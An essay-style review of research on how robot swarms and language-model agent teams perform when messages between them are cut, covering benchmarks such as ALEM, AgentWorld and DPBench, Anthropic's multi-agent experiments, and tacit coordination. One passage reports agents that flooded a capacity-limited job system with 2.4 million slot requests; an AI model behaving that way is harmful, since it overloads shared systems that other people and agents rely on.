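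The expert in the last row, an existing controller that supplied the training examples, uses no messages. It avoids collisions because it can see every other robot's position and movement. Much of the messages' benefit therefore comes from the fact that each robot can see only one neighbour, and robots with wider vision would probably lose less performance if communication were cut. Koirala and Campbell also ran the trained network on four real robots, which swapped places across a square. That trial showed that the method works outside simulation, but it did not include message loss.

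### Underground robots and jammed drones

Outside the laboratory, robots often lose contact with their human operators as well as with each other. The best-known test of this was the Subterranean Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA held between 2018 and 2021. Teams sent robots into tunnels, caves and underground buildings to find objects such as backpacks and phones. Rock blocks radio signals, so several teams had their robots drop small relay radios as they went. Beyond the last relay, a robot could keep exploring by itself, but its team scored a point for an object only if the report reached the base station before time ran out.

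Losing contact therefore slowed these teams more than it reduced their skill. If a robot loses contact 20 minutes into an hour-long run, it has to turn back by the 40-minute mark to report what it found before the run ends, assuming it travels at the same speed both ways. Another robot could save some of that time by meeting it partway and carrying the report back, if the two had agreed on a meeting place beforehand.

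Radio jamming of drones has been widespread in the war in Ukraine. Drone makers responded by replacing the radio link with a thin optical fibre that unwinds behind the drone, or by adding software that keeps the drone on course towards a target the pilot has already chosen. Most of these drones have their own pilot, and jamming cuts the link between the two, so we can learn little from this about how a group of drones would perform if they couldn't send each other messages.

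Jamming can do more harm than a pure communication cut because it can also block satellite navigation. Talamali and colleagues' robots could travel to a site they had never visited because a camera system gave them their positions. A robot that didn't know its position could receive the site's coordinates and still be unable to go there. An experiment that removes only the messages would not measure this harm.

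### What a swarm can do in silence

Olfati-Saber and colleagues distinguish between tasks in which robots only have to settle on the same value and tasks in which that value must be a particular function of what they all know, such as the average of their readings. Robots that only have to match can follow a convention set in advance, such as heading north or meeting at the entrance. A convention can't give them the average of their readings, because it is set before they take those readings.

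| Task | After a full cut | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searching areas assigned in advance | Mostly survives | Each robot needs only its own area, but nobody takes over if it breaks down |
| Moving towards a light | Survives | Each robot can sense the light |
| Avoiding collisions or keeping formation | Survives if the robots see enough of each other | Sight replaces the messages |
| Agreeing on the best site | Survives with accurate sensors, fails with noisy ones | Silent robots cannot correct each other's errors |
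| Averaging readings from different places | Fails | No robot has the others' readings |
| Reporting finds to a base | Stops until a robot returns | The report has to travel with the robot |

The table assumes that the robots can still sense their surroundings and know roughly where they are. Without radio, they can also still mark the ground or move objects for other robots to find.

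## Language-model agents on tasks that need joint action

A robot that can't communicate can still search its own area, but it can't carry a heavy beam alone. Researchers have tested language-model agents on two recent benchmarks that require similar joint action, both with and without messages between the agents.

### A survival game with two scores

Tessera and colleagues designed their survival game, ALEM, to measure teamwork separately from skill at the game. Three agents (a forager, a miner and a warrior) gather materials, make tools, fight monsters and descend through nine levels. An episode lasts up to 10,000 steps but ends early if all three die. The game rewards 93 achievements, 27 of which require agents to work together.

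The tasks range from loosely to very tightly coupled. In a loosely coupled task, one agent gathers wood for a pickaxe that lets another mine stone much later. In a handover, one agent starts a job and another has to finish it within a few steps. In a simultaneous task, two or three agents must stand on different sides of the same tree, rock or building site and act on the same step. Some simultaneous tasks fail unless enough agents take part, while others can be done by one agent but give a bonus for joint action. The game reassigns these requirements in every episode, so agents cannot memorise them.

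A difficulty setting tightens the requirements without changing the map. The time limit for a handover is 9 to 17 steps on Easy and 3 to 6 on Hard. An agent working outside its speciality succeeds 70% of the time on Easy and 10% on Hard. More of the joint tasks also need all three agents on Hard.

Timing matters a lot to agents that cannot talk. In an invented example, each agent in a team of three acts on a certain rock in one step out of five, at random. When one agent acts, a particular teammate acts on the same step 20% of the time, and both teammates do so only 4% of the time. If the task is a handover that allows six steps for a teammate to act, a particular teammate acts in time 74% of the time (1 − 0.8⁶). Real agents don't act at random, but larger teams are harder for them too. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that copies of one model often coordinated well without messages in one-off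 two-player games, but much less reliably in larger teams.

ALEM's coordination score covers the joint achievements, and its ordinary score covers the rest. Each is a percentage of the maximum reward in its category. Tessera and colleagues tested the removal of messages on the Hard setting, with teams running Gemini 3.1 Pro and teams running the smaller open model Gemma 4 31B. The table includes 95% confidence intervals for the scores with messages, which reflect variation between episodes.

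| Team and score | With messages | Without messages | Retained share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini, coordination | 17.5 (13.5 to 21.5) | 5.3 | 30% |
| Gemma, coordination | 8.8 (6.9 to 10.9) | 3.8 | 43% |
| Gemini, ordinary | 13.8 (11.2 to 16.6) | 11.6 | 84% |
| Gemma, ordinary | 7.3 (5.9 to 8.9) | 8.3 | 114% |

The paper shows the intervals for the silent teams only in a chart, but both of these teams' coordination scores are far below the intervals for teams with messages, so the loss on joint tasks is very probably real. The silent teams' ordinary scores both fall inside the intervals for teams with messages, so the apparent improvement in Gemma's ordinary score may be chance.

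### What the messages contained

Even without messages, each agent in ALEM can see its teammates' positions and health and how many agents a nearby target needs, because its prompt includes this information. Asking for materials is a separate action in the game, so agents that can't send messages could probably still request wood or iron from each other.

The messages mostly settled who should do what, and when. Tessera and colleagues had another language model label about 2,400 of them by what they did, drawn from all three difficulty settings:

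| Function of the message | Gemini | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names a target for two or more agents | 39% | 31% |
| Asks a particular teammate to do something | 41% | 31% |
| Coordinates the timing of actions | 36% | 22% |
| Sets out a plan of several steps | 51% | 20% |

The agents used the channel to give instructions and announce intentions, with little discussion. In one message, a Gemini agent picked a tree that needed three agents, assigned each a side to stand on and told them to wait until everyone was ready. Fewer than 2% of messages on the Hard setting contained a question.

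This fits the pattern of losses. Without messages, three agents may all see the same joint targets and still go to different ones, or reach the same tree and act on different steps. Making a sword or eating seldom needs that kind of agreement. However, the labels are only indirect evidence because they describe teams that could talk. The labels were also not checked by a human.

Gemini's lead over Gemma on the coordination score was 8.7 points with messages and 1.5 without them. Most of Gemini's advantage in teamwork therefore depended on communication. Gemini's coordination score fell less when the researchers removed its private notes (to 13.1) or reduced its reasoning (to 9.7) than when they removed messages.

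Messaging helps little if agents don't know which tasks need a partner. Gemma scored 0.7 on coordination when it could send messages but its prompt left out the rules and hints about joint tasks. The silent Gemma team, which had the rules and hints, scored 3.8. Giving the messaging team this information raised its coordination score to 8.8 but lowered its ordinary score from 10.1 to 7.3, probably because the agents spent more time on joint tasks. Silent agents may give up on some joint tasks and so have more time for ordinary ones, which could explain the rise in Gemma's ordinary score if it isn't chance.

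Other agents coordinate poorly even when they communicate. Teams running GPT-5.4 had the second-highest ordinary score on Hard, at 11.8, but they scored only 4.2 on coordination with messaging, slightly below Gemini's 5.3 without messaging.

### Specialists who depend on each other's work

In *AgentWorld*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested longer chains of work in an online role-playing game. Each of the 100 main tasks involves 3 to 20 agents with different skills, starting places and belongings, and allows 25 to 55 rounds. In every round, each agent takes one action, such as harvesting, fighting, handing over an item or sending a chat message. An agent can learn what its teammates have observed or done elsewhere only if they tell it.

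In one of the smaller tasks, three agents have to produce a magic staff. A lumberjack cuts logs, a woodworker turns them into sticks, and a wizard combines five sticks with a bead the wizard already has. One log makes four sticks, so the team needs two logs. Larger tasks have the same structure with more agents, such as miners who supply a smelter, who in turn supplies several smiths. A program checks the result, and the team succeeds only if it meets every condition.

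The researchers compared several kinds of team, all running Gemini 3 Flash except the one that moved at random. The paper gives percentages, and the last column shows the task counts that would produce them.

| Team | Tasks completed | Likely count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random moves | 5.7% | 2 of 35 |
| No messages, with a plan written by people | 17.6% | 6 of 34 |
| No messages and no plan | 22.9% | 8 of 35 |
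| One agent playing every role | 28.6% | 10 of 35 |
| Usual team, with messages | 52.0% | 52 of 100 |
| Team with a coordinator who sees every message | 60.0% | 21 of 35 |

The usual team's figure comes from all 100 tasks, while the other figures appear to come from about 35. In a separate test on 35 tasks, the usual team completed 19 (54.3%). If these were the same tasks, the team without messages or a plan completed 8, or 42% as many. A gap of 11 tasks out of 35 is unlikely to be due to chance.

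Some of the silent team's successes probably needed little teamwork, since random moves were enough to complete two tasks. Across the four main models, teams with messages completed 50% to 100% of the survival tasks but at most half of what Shu and colleagues call coordination tasks. If fewer of the tasks were easy, teams would probably keep a smaller share of their success rate without messages.

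The agent that played every role completed about as many tasks as the silent teams did, although it took only one action per round while a team of ten took ten. It had all the skills and belongings and didn't have to explain anything to anyone. Without messages, the extra agents added almost nothing, although a silent team also saves the actions that other teams spend on messages.

Agents that sent more messages did not always complete more tasks. GPT-5 Mini's agents sent 44 messages per task and completed 36% of the tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash's agents sent 11 and completed 52%. The researchers found 61 faulty messages in Gemini's runs, and 23 were out of date or redundant, such as a request for sticks after the wizard had already made the staff. Letting one coordinator see every message may have helped, but in a separate test the team with a coordinator completed only two more tasks than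 the usual team.

### Why a written plan can leave agents stalled

A plan agreed beforehand clearly did not come close to replacing messages. Silent teams that received a plan completed 6 of 34 tasks, compared with 8 of 35 for silent teams without one. The difference is too small to show that the plan did harm.

Shu and colleagues suggest that agents with a fixed plan got stuck because they couldn't check their teammates' progress or change the plan when something went wrong. Suppose a plan for the magic staff tells the lumberjack to deliver two logs by round 5, the woodworker to make the sticks next, and the wizard to finish the staff by round 10. A monster attacks the lumberjack, and no logs arrive. The woodworker can't tell whether the logs are late or never coming, so it waits, and the wizard waits for the woodworker. With messages, the lumberjack could report the delay and the woodworker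 could go and help. Even without messages, a woodworker with no plan might do better, because it could start looking for logs as soon as it noticed it had none.

Instructions given in advance work much better when they don't depend on a teammate's progress. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses a classic puzzle in which five agents sit in a circle with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each agent needs the forks on both sides to eat. If every agent picks up the fork on its left at the same moment, they deadlock, each holding one fork and waiting for another. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash when all five agents acted at once.

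| Condition | Games that ended in deadlock | Games played |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No messages | 90% | 30 |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% | 30 |
| Three rounds of messages before each move | 0% | 20 |
| No messages, with a rule about which fork to take first | 0% | 20 |

The rule was for even-numbered agents to reach for the right fork first and odd-numbered agents to reach for the left. It completely replaced the messages because it gave neighbours different roles, and those roles stay correct whatever happens during the game. A rule would not work as well for the lumberjack's logs, because no rule can ensure that they arrive on time.

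A single round of messages probably helped so little because all five agents wrote at the same time, so they could all announce the same intention before reading the others' messages. With more rounds, they could react to one another. Copies of the same model are especially likely to clash when they can't communicate, because they tend to reason alike. Without messages or the rule, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of games and Claude Opus 4.5 in 55%, compared with 13% for agents moving at random. With only 20 or 30 games per condition, though, the difference between GPT-5.2 and the random agents could be due to chance.

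The success of the fork rule suggests that ALEM's silent agents could have done better with a convention given to them in advance. They know the step number and the map coordinates, so their prompts could have told them to go to the northernmost joint target in view and act on every tenth step. Tessera and colleagues did not test a convention like this. The 12 points that Gemini lost are therefore due partly to the lack of messages and perhaps partly to the lack of a good silent method.

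### How coupling affects the retained share

ALEM gives the clearest evidence that losing communication does more harm when tasks are more tightly coupled. Without communication, the same agents in the same world kept 30% or 43% of their coordination scores but most or all of their ordinary scores. Coupling may not explain the whole gap, because coordination and ordinary achievements also differ in other ways. Comparing silent teams on handovers and on simultaneous tasks would be a better test, but Tessera and colleagues report only those teams' overall coordination and ordinary scores.

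Timing is less strict in AgentWorld than in ALEM. A log that arrives three rounds late can still be made into part of a staff, whereas an ALEM agent that acts one step late fails a task that requires simultaneous action. But AgentWorld's agents depend on each other just as much, since the wizard can't make anything until the sticks arrive. The silent teams in AgentWorld had about 42% as many successes as the usual team, close to the figures for ALEM's joint tasks. Extra time apparently did little to help agents that still needed something from their teammates.

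The comparison is rough because the studies score success differently. ALEM counts each achievement, while AgentWorld counts only finished tasks. If a task takes ten steps and a silent team gets each one right 90% of the time, it finishes the task only 35% of the time. Scoring each step separately would put the retained share at 90%.

Cutting communication can reduce a team's success rate to zero when each agent needs a fact that only its partner can supply. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), neither of two agents had the input for its partner's half of the job, but each could read what the other left in a shared store. With gpt-5-nano, both agents succeeded in 15 of 49 trials with the store and in none of 49 without it. A second laboratory repeated the experiment and found a drop from 8 of 50 to zero. Pairs running the newer model Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded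 in at most 1 of 50 trials even with the store, too few to calculate a meaningful share of success retained without it.

At the other extreme, the agents' work hardly overlaps. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a large group of agents search for software bugs, a task in which one agent missing a bug does not undermine another's work. It found that coordination became much harder when agents had to build on each other's work, as they do in large software projects.

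Agents that cannot talk might learn to coordinate by watching each other, but only if their teammates' behaviour is predictable enough. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), agents played simple games in which they repeatedly chose between two actions. They switched actions 64% of the time without messages and 19% of the time with them, so messages also made the agents easier to predict.

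### How far the results apply

Even with messages, the teams in ALEM were far from mastering the game. Gemini 3.1 Pro's teams earned 15.4% of the total reward on the Hard setting. Three of the researchers, playing as a team and talking freely, earned 22.1% in a single session, although they stopped after 455 of the 10,000 steps. A team that coordinated much better would have more to lose if communication were cut, but it might also cope better without it.

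These tests covered few models. Tessera and colleagues tested two without messages, with only ten episodes per difficulty setting for Gemini, and Shu and colleagues tested one. All the agents played games with fixed rules, short lists of possible actions and prompts that explained much of what they needed to know. The silent teams never had messages, so the experiments don't show what happens when a team loses contact halfway through a plan.

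The models in both benchmarks are also weaker than the best now available, and there is little evidence on how newer models perform without messages. One exception is the red-or-blue game described earlier, which tested ChatGPT 5.6-sol, but its silent agents could still see their neighbours' choices.

Stronger models may well keep a smaller share of their score when communication is cut, because they can gain more from a working channel. In ALEM, Gemini kept a smaller share of its coordination score than Gemma did, but Gemini teams still scored higher than Gemma teams without communication.

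## Language-model agents on work that can be divided

The agents in ALEM and AgentWorld needed each other's help at particular moments. Much other work, such as checking a stack of contracts, can be split into pieces that one agent can finish alone. Ten agents that never communicate can check the stack much faster than one agent can, so we have to compare a connected group with the same agents working separately to find out what communication adds.

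### A search for software flaws

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) comes close to this comparison. In the connected version, 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had the same instructions and its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each flaw was real and new. In the other version, each agent searched an assigned part of the code and never communicated with the others.

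| | Independent agents | Connected agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws found | 21 | 266 |
| Tokens used | 6.5 million | 27 million |
| Tokens per flaw | 310,000 | 102,000 |
| Flaws in the assigned areas | 21 | About 133 |
| Tokens per flaw in the assigned areas | 310,000 | About 203,000 |

The connected group found almost 13 times as many flaws as the independent agents but used four times as many tokens, so it found about three times as many per token. Much of that remaining advantage came from where the agents looked, since about half of the flaws the group found were outside the core directories that Anthropic had assigned to the independent agents.

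Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens used per flaw found in those directories. The table suggests a modest advantage for the connected group, and it understates the group's efficiency because it includes all the tokens the group used elsewhere. But "about half" is a rough figure and 21 finds is a small number, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

The two versions differed in where agents could search as well as in whether they could communicate. Only the connected agents could go wherever flaws seemed easiest to find, which doesn't require a forum. A third group, free to search anywhere but unable to communicate, would have shown how much the forum contributed, but Anthropic does not report one. Agents in such a group, with the same model and instructions, might have crowded into the same places. The connected agents also built their own tools and specialised in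 particular kinds of flaw, which was probably easier when they could see what the others were doing.

Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, and Anthropic describes the methods as largely complementary. However, the independent agents found just 21 flaws, so the connected group found more than half of them. The other nine would raise the group's total by only 3%, so the independent agents added much less to the group's list than the group added to theirs.

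The overlap also gives a rough estimate of the total number of flaws. If the connected group found 12 of the 21 flaws on the other list, or 57%, it probably found a similar share of all the flaws in the assigned directories. It found 133 there, so the total would be about 230. The true number is probably higher, because easy flaws are more likely than hard ones to appear on both lists.

The independent agents had therefore found less than a tenth of the available flaws and were not yet running out of flaws to find. At the same rate, they would have found about 87 with 27 million tokens, which is 33% of the connected group's total, or 65% of its finds in the same directories. The 33% figure also reflects the connected group's freedom to search anywhere, so the 65% figure is a better guide to the effect of communication.

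### When silence costs little

In *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025), Almutairi, Belcher and colleagues removed only the messages between agents, and the agents did just as well. In the simulated rescue, agents search a building for 35 victims and carry them to a hospital one at a time. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now old. The table shows how long they took on the easiest map, averaged over three runs.

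| Condition | Steps to rescue all 35 victims |
| --- | --- |
| Full system | 731 |
| Without messages | 718 |
| Without memory | 1,062 |

The 12-step difference between the first two rows is much smaller than the usual variation between runs. The rescue was 45% slower when the agents had no memory, because they searched the same rooms again. For this task, memory helped the agents far more than communication did.

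The work also divided almost perfectly. Two agents needed 1,903 steps on the same map and five needed 731, so 2.5 times as many agents finished about 2.6 times as fast. Adding agents would have helped less if they had got in each other's way or repeated each other's searches.

However, the silent agents may not have been completely cut off, because the simulation's software notifies the other agents of the outcome of each action, and Almutairi and colleagues do not mention turning this off. They also tested silence only on the easiest map. On the hardest map, five agents took 1,686 steps, and reports of which rooms were empty might have saved them more time than on the easiest one.

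Lack of communication does more harm when agents doing separate jobs compete for the same resource. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic suggests that a forum could let agents agree on how to take turns, though this would depend on their instructions and on the model's tendency to cooperate.

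### Proofs that agents build together

A long proof can be divided too, but its pieces have to fit together. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

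The agents' first attempts failed because, after some early success, they lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that they lost track of which results depended on which, and duplicated work. The agents could communicate, but this was evidently not enough to give them a shared understanding of what remained to be done.

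The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform developed at Columbia University. Prove2Me stores the proof as a graph in which each statement links to the smaller statements it depends on. Any agent can split a statement into parts, and the others can look up which parts are ready to prove. The parts are stored in separate files, so agents can work in parallel without overwriting each other. The run took 11 days and about six billion output tokens, and the finished proof uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

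The agents also used their channels to catch mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent found an error in another's plan for part of the proof. The second agent checked the objection, agreed and dropped the plan. An isolated agent might have followed the plan for much longer before noticing the error.

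In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) then repeated the proof with 1,000 agents and without Prove2Me. Each agent worked on its own virtual machine without internet access. The agents shared a code repository and an ordinary database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. One agent led the team and assigned work to the other 999. The team finished in 28.7 hours and used a third as many output tokens as the first team.

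The second team had a considerable head start. It received 60 statements to prove (the theorem itself and 59 milestones), the definitions used in them, a one-sentence sketch of the proof and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. It also ran a newer model. Its greater speed therefore can't be credited to the database or the number of agents alone.

No disconnected group attempted the same task, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the agents depended on their channels, but it does allow some rough limits. The team worked for 28,700 agent-hours, which would take a single agent more than three years at the same pace. Without any channel, the 1,000 agents could still have started on the 60 statements, because Lean lets a user assume one statement while proving another. But about 17 agents would have been working on each statement with no way to divide it up, and none could have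 assembled the whole proof.

Shared files play the same part in large software projects. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes how 16 agents working on one codebase wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. The compiler can build version 6.9 of the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. Agents on a project like this need to see the current code even if they never message each other, so closing a chat forum would probably harm them much less than cutting off their access to the repository.

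### Why an open channel can disappoint

Anthropic tested how well agents use an open channel by giving each agent part of the evidence needed for a decision, much as Li, Naito and Shirado did in the experiment described earlier.

An invented example shows why this is hard. Four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All of them know the same three good things about the first candidate, and each knows a different good thing about the second. Every agent therefore prefers the first candidate, although the second is ahead by four points to three. The group will see this only if all four agents mention their private facts. If each does so 80% of the time, all four facts come out in 41% of discussions (0.8⁴). At 95%, they come out in 81%.

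Anthropic gave groups of four agents choices like this about hiring, investments and property. After a discussion, each agent voted, and the group succeeded if a majority chose the better option. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups running the other models succeeded in 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. If four agents voted at random, at least three would choose the better option 31% of the time, so some of the groups did worse than chance even though they could communicate.

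Anthropic does not report how the agents would have voted before the discussion. If they had only the misleading evidence, nearly all of them would probably have chosen wrongly, as the agents in Li and colleagues' study did. In that case, cutting off all communication would lower the accuracy of Mythos 5 groups by about 85 percentage points and that of the other groups by at most 36.

Agents can also do badly because they believe false reports. In another test, an agent chose between routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle identify the unreliable scout, but nobody warned it that any scout might lie. As the lies became more frequent, agents running Claude Sonnet models fell to about 62% accuracy, while those running Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Losing contact with the lying scout would have helped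 the weaker agents.

Agents on a shared project may do a lot of work that never becomes part of it. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. To add to the game, an agent had to open a pull request, a proposed change that someone must merge into the main version of the code. The share of proposals that the agents merged fell as the groups grew, most steeply for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, groups running these models opened 876 and 980 proposals and closed few of them. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The number of pairs of agents whose work could conflict rises from 45 in a group of 10 to 3,160 in a group of 80.

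Groups running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their proposals, but only because the agents hardly worked together. The typical agent stuck to files it had written almost entirely by itself. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively large amounts of shared code. A high merge rate is therefore weak evidence of teamwork, and agents that keep to their own files would probably lose little if their forum closed. All the games were bad, and instructions that assigned roles or put one agent in charge as chief executive made little difference.

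Larger groups also use more resources to coordinate. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when agents built web applications, token use per agent fell as groups grew to about eight members, then rose. Token use doesn't measure the quality of the work, so larger groups may still have produced better applications.

### Hiding parts of the messages

Some messages contain text that makes the group perform worse. To find it, Chun and Ahmed (*What Do Agents Communicate?*, 2026) sorted the text of messages between three agents into five kinds: answers, reasoning, checks, references to another agent's work, and statements that an answer had not changed. They then blanked out one kind at a time and reran the tasks, which covered maths, code and general questions. As a control, they blanked out random text of the same length, which barely changed the results.

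The effects depended on how the team worked. In one design, agents without assigned roles took turns improving a solution. Hiding their answers raised accuracy in maths from 33% to 50% with one version of the model and from 35% to 53% with another. An agent that sees a finished answer may adopt it instead of working through the problem. In a second design, the agents took turns but had different roles. Hiding their reasoning lowered accuracy in maths from 59% to 43% with one version and from 60% to 41% with the other, perhaps because each agent was building on the previous one's steps.

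Some of the other results are hard to believe. One reported improvement would put accuracy at 105%. In another case, accuracy supposedly fell by 31 percentage points when references that appeared in fewer than one message in a thousand were removed. The results for answers and reasoning are more credible, because nearly all messages in those teams contained them and both Qwen2.5 versions tested showed the same effect. Qwen2.5 is an open model from 2024, and newer models may be less inclined to copy.

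Chun and Ahmed never cut communication completely, so their results don't show how the teams would perform without it. The results do suggest that a partial cut could improve a group's performance if it happened to remove the right things.

### Comparison at equal computing cost

Five agents may do better than one only because they use five times as much computation. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this advantage by giving every design the same total budget, an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task. They tested a single agent and four kinds of group on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

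| Design | How it works | Average success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | One agent does the whole task | 46.6% |
| Independent | Agents work apart, and the software joins their outputs | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | All the agents debate in rounds | 47.7% |
| Centralised | A coordinator assigns and checks the work | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | A coordinator, plus some direct messages between agents | 45.2% |

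The independent agents succeeded 78% as often as the debating agents. But the debating agents did hardly better than a single agent, so communication mostly made up for the loss from splitting the budget. The averages seem to cover only four of the six benchmarks. Including the other two would put the single agent at about 45.5% and the independent agents at about 38%, so the single agent would still do better.

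The independent design was also a weak baseline for agents working without messages, because the software combined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. A vote at the end might have removed some of the errors without requiring any messages between the agents.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. In the next table, the figures marked "about" come from percentage changes that Kim and colleagues report.

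| Task | Single agent | Independent agents | Best connected group | Independent as a share of connected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | About 55% | 63.1% | 87% |
| Web research | 31.8% | About 21% | 34.7% | 60% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | About 56% | 66.4% | 84% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 44.4% | 51.1% | 87% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 34.6% | 49% |

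Financial analysis suits a group because one agent can read the news about a company while another reads its official filings and a third looks at its operations. The best group whose agents could communicate scored 28 points more than the single agent. Independent agents scored about 20 points more than the single agent without communicating, so most of the benefit came from dividing the work.

Every kind of group did much worse than a single agent at crafting items in Minecraft, and the independent agents did worst. Crafting an item takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials into place and makes the item. In one example, a centralised group had one agent research the recipe, a second check the inventory and a third do the crafting. Only the third was necessary, and the other two used tokens that it could have used for thinking.

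#### How errors grow

In the paper, independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for groups with a coordinator. These figures are estimates, based on records of the agents' work, of how much extra work their failures caused. They are not ratios of failed tasks, because the single agent already failed on 53% of tasks and no group could fail 17 times as often. Independent agents failed on 63% of tasks, or 1.2 times as many as the single agent, and groups with a coordinator failed about as often as the single agent did.

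Communication made some errors less common but introduced others. Independent agents overlooked something already established in 24.1% of cases, compared with 8.3% for groups with a coordinator. But independent agents cannot misread each other's messages or clash over who does what. These failures occurred in 1.8% of cases with a coordinator, 3.2% with debate and 12.4% in the hybrid design, which had the most complicated rules.

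#### Do stronger agents gain less?

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. A single agent scored well below this level on financial analysis, and using a group improved the results greatly. On the software task, where the single agent scored above it, all four kinds of group did slightly worse. The rule was also correct for 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark that they checked, which covered the software task and a set of command-line tasks.

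There are exceptions, such as the office tasks, where debate helped a little even though a single agent already succeeded 63% of the time. The Minecraft task was also above the threshold, but its fixed order of steps explains its poor results at least as well as the threshold does.

The statistical support is weaker than the paper suggests. One term in the researchers' model represents the claim that extra agents help less when a single agent does well. That term is no longer clearly significant once they account for the data coming from only six benchmarks. They cite another term that remains significant, but it shows only that groups tend to do better on tasks where single agents do better.

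In Anthropic's split-evidence test, by contrast, the strongest model gained the most from discussion. The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. On Kim and colleagues' benchmarks, a single agent could look up everything it needed, so a more capable agent needed less help. In the split-evidence test, no agent had enough information to choose correctly alone, so a more capable agent could do better only by communicating better.

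#### What a small budget can show

Kim and colleagues estimate that when the total number of tokens is fixed, each agent has too few left for reasoning once a group grows beyond three or four members. Debating groups took an average of 26 turns per task, while single agents took 7. With 4,800 tokens for the whole task, a group has about 180 tokens per turn and a single agent has about 670.

It is unclear whether the budgets were equal. The paper also reports that debating groups had about a third as many successes per token as single agents. With equal budgets and nearly equal success rates, both should have had almost the same number of successes per token. If the groups used more tokens, a fair comparison would be even less favourable to them.

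The limit of three or four agents probably doesn't apply to much longer tasks. The 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem used about two million output tokens each, over 400 times the budget for an entire task in Kim and colleagues' study. With that many tokens, an agent can read and write many messages and still have most of its budget left for the work. Comparing designs at equal token budgets also leaves out time, which is often the main reason to use a group. If two designs use the same number of tokens and succeed equally often, one that finishes in a day is more useful than one that takes a month.

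## How agents coordinate without exchanging messages

Agents that divide their work into independent parts rarely need messages. Even when their actions have to fit together, agents can sometimes coordinate without messages, which game theorists call tacit coordination. They may follow a plan they made earlier, choose the option that seems most obvious, rely on thinking alike, or respond to traces that other agents leave in the environment.

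### Plans and private conventions

Agents can agree on a meeting place, a division of work or a shared random seed before they separate. Such a plan works as long as its instructions stay correct no matter what happens afterward. The fork rule described earlier replaced messages completely, but AgentWorld's written plan, whose steps depended on one another, did not.

Agents that train together can also develop a shared plan that nobody designed. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) studied this in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* using Hanabi, a card game in which partners build five coloured stacks for up to 25 points. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and can communicate only through a limited number of hints about colour or number. Pairs that train together give these hints private meanings. One agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card",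 while an agent from another pair took it to mean "play your second card". Although every hint arrived, agents scored 23.97 with their training partner and 2.52 with one from another pair.

Agents that have never trained together can coordinate by choosing an option that stands out. In one simple game, two agents each choose one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Matching on any of the first nine levers earns 1 point, and matching on the tenth earns 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine. Agents that have not trained together cannot know which one, so if they choose among the nine at random, they match one time in nine and earn 0.11 points on average. If both choose the tenth lever, they earn 0.9, and both can identify it because it is the only lever with a different reward.

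Other-Play trains agents to find choices like this. In every practice game, the software shuffles the names of the colours separately for each agent. Hanabi's rules treat all colours alike, so the game stays the same, but a code that depends on particular colours stops working. Ordinary training aims to maximise J(π₁, π₂), the average score of two policies playing together, while Other-Play aims to maximise the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged.

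| Training | Score with training partner | Score with a stranger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Ordinary, with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play, with the extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play raised agents' scores with strangers sixfold and barely lowered their scores with familiar partners. The extra task, in which agents predict whether a card is safe to play or discard, helped slightly more than Other-Play when used alone, probably because it encourages agents to act on facts about the cards. In a small test, 20 members of a board-game club scored 15.75 on average with the best Other-Play agent and 9.15 with an ordinary one.

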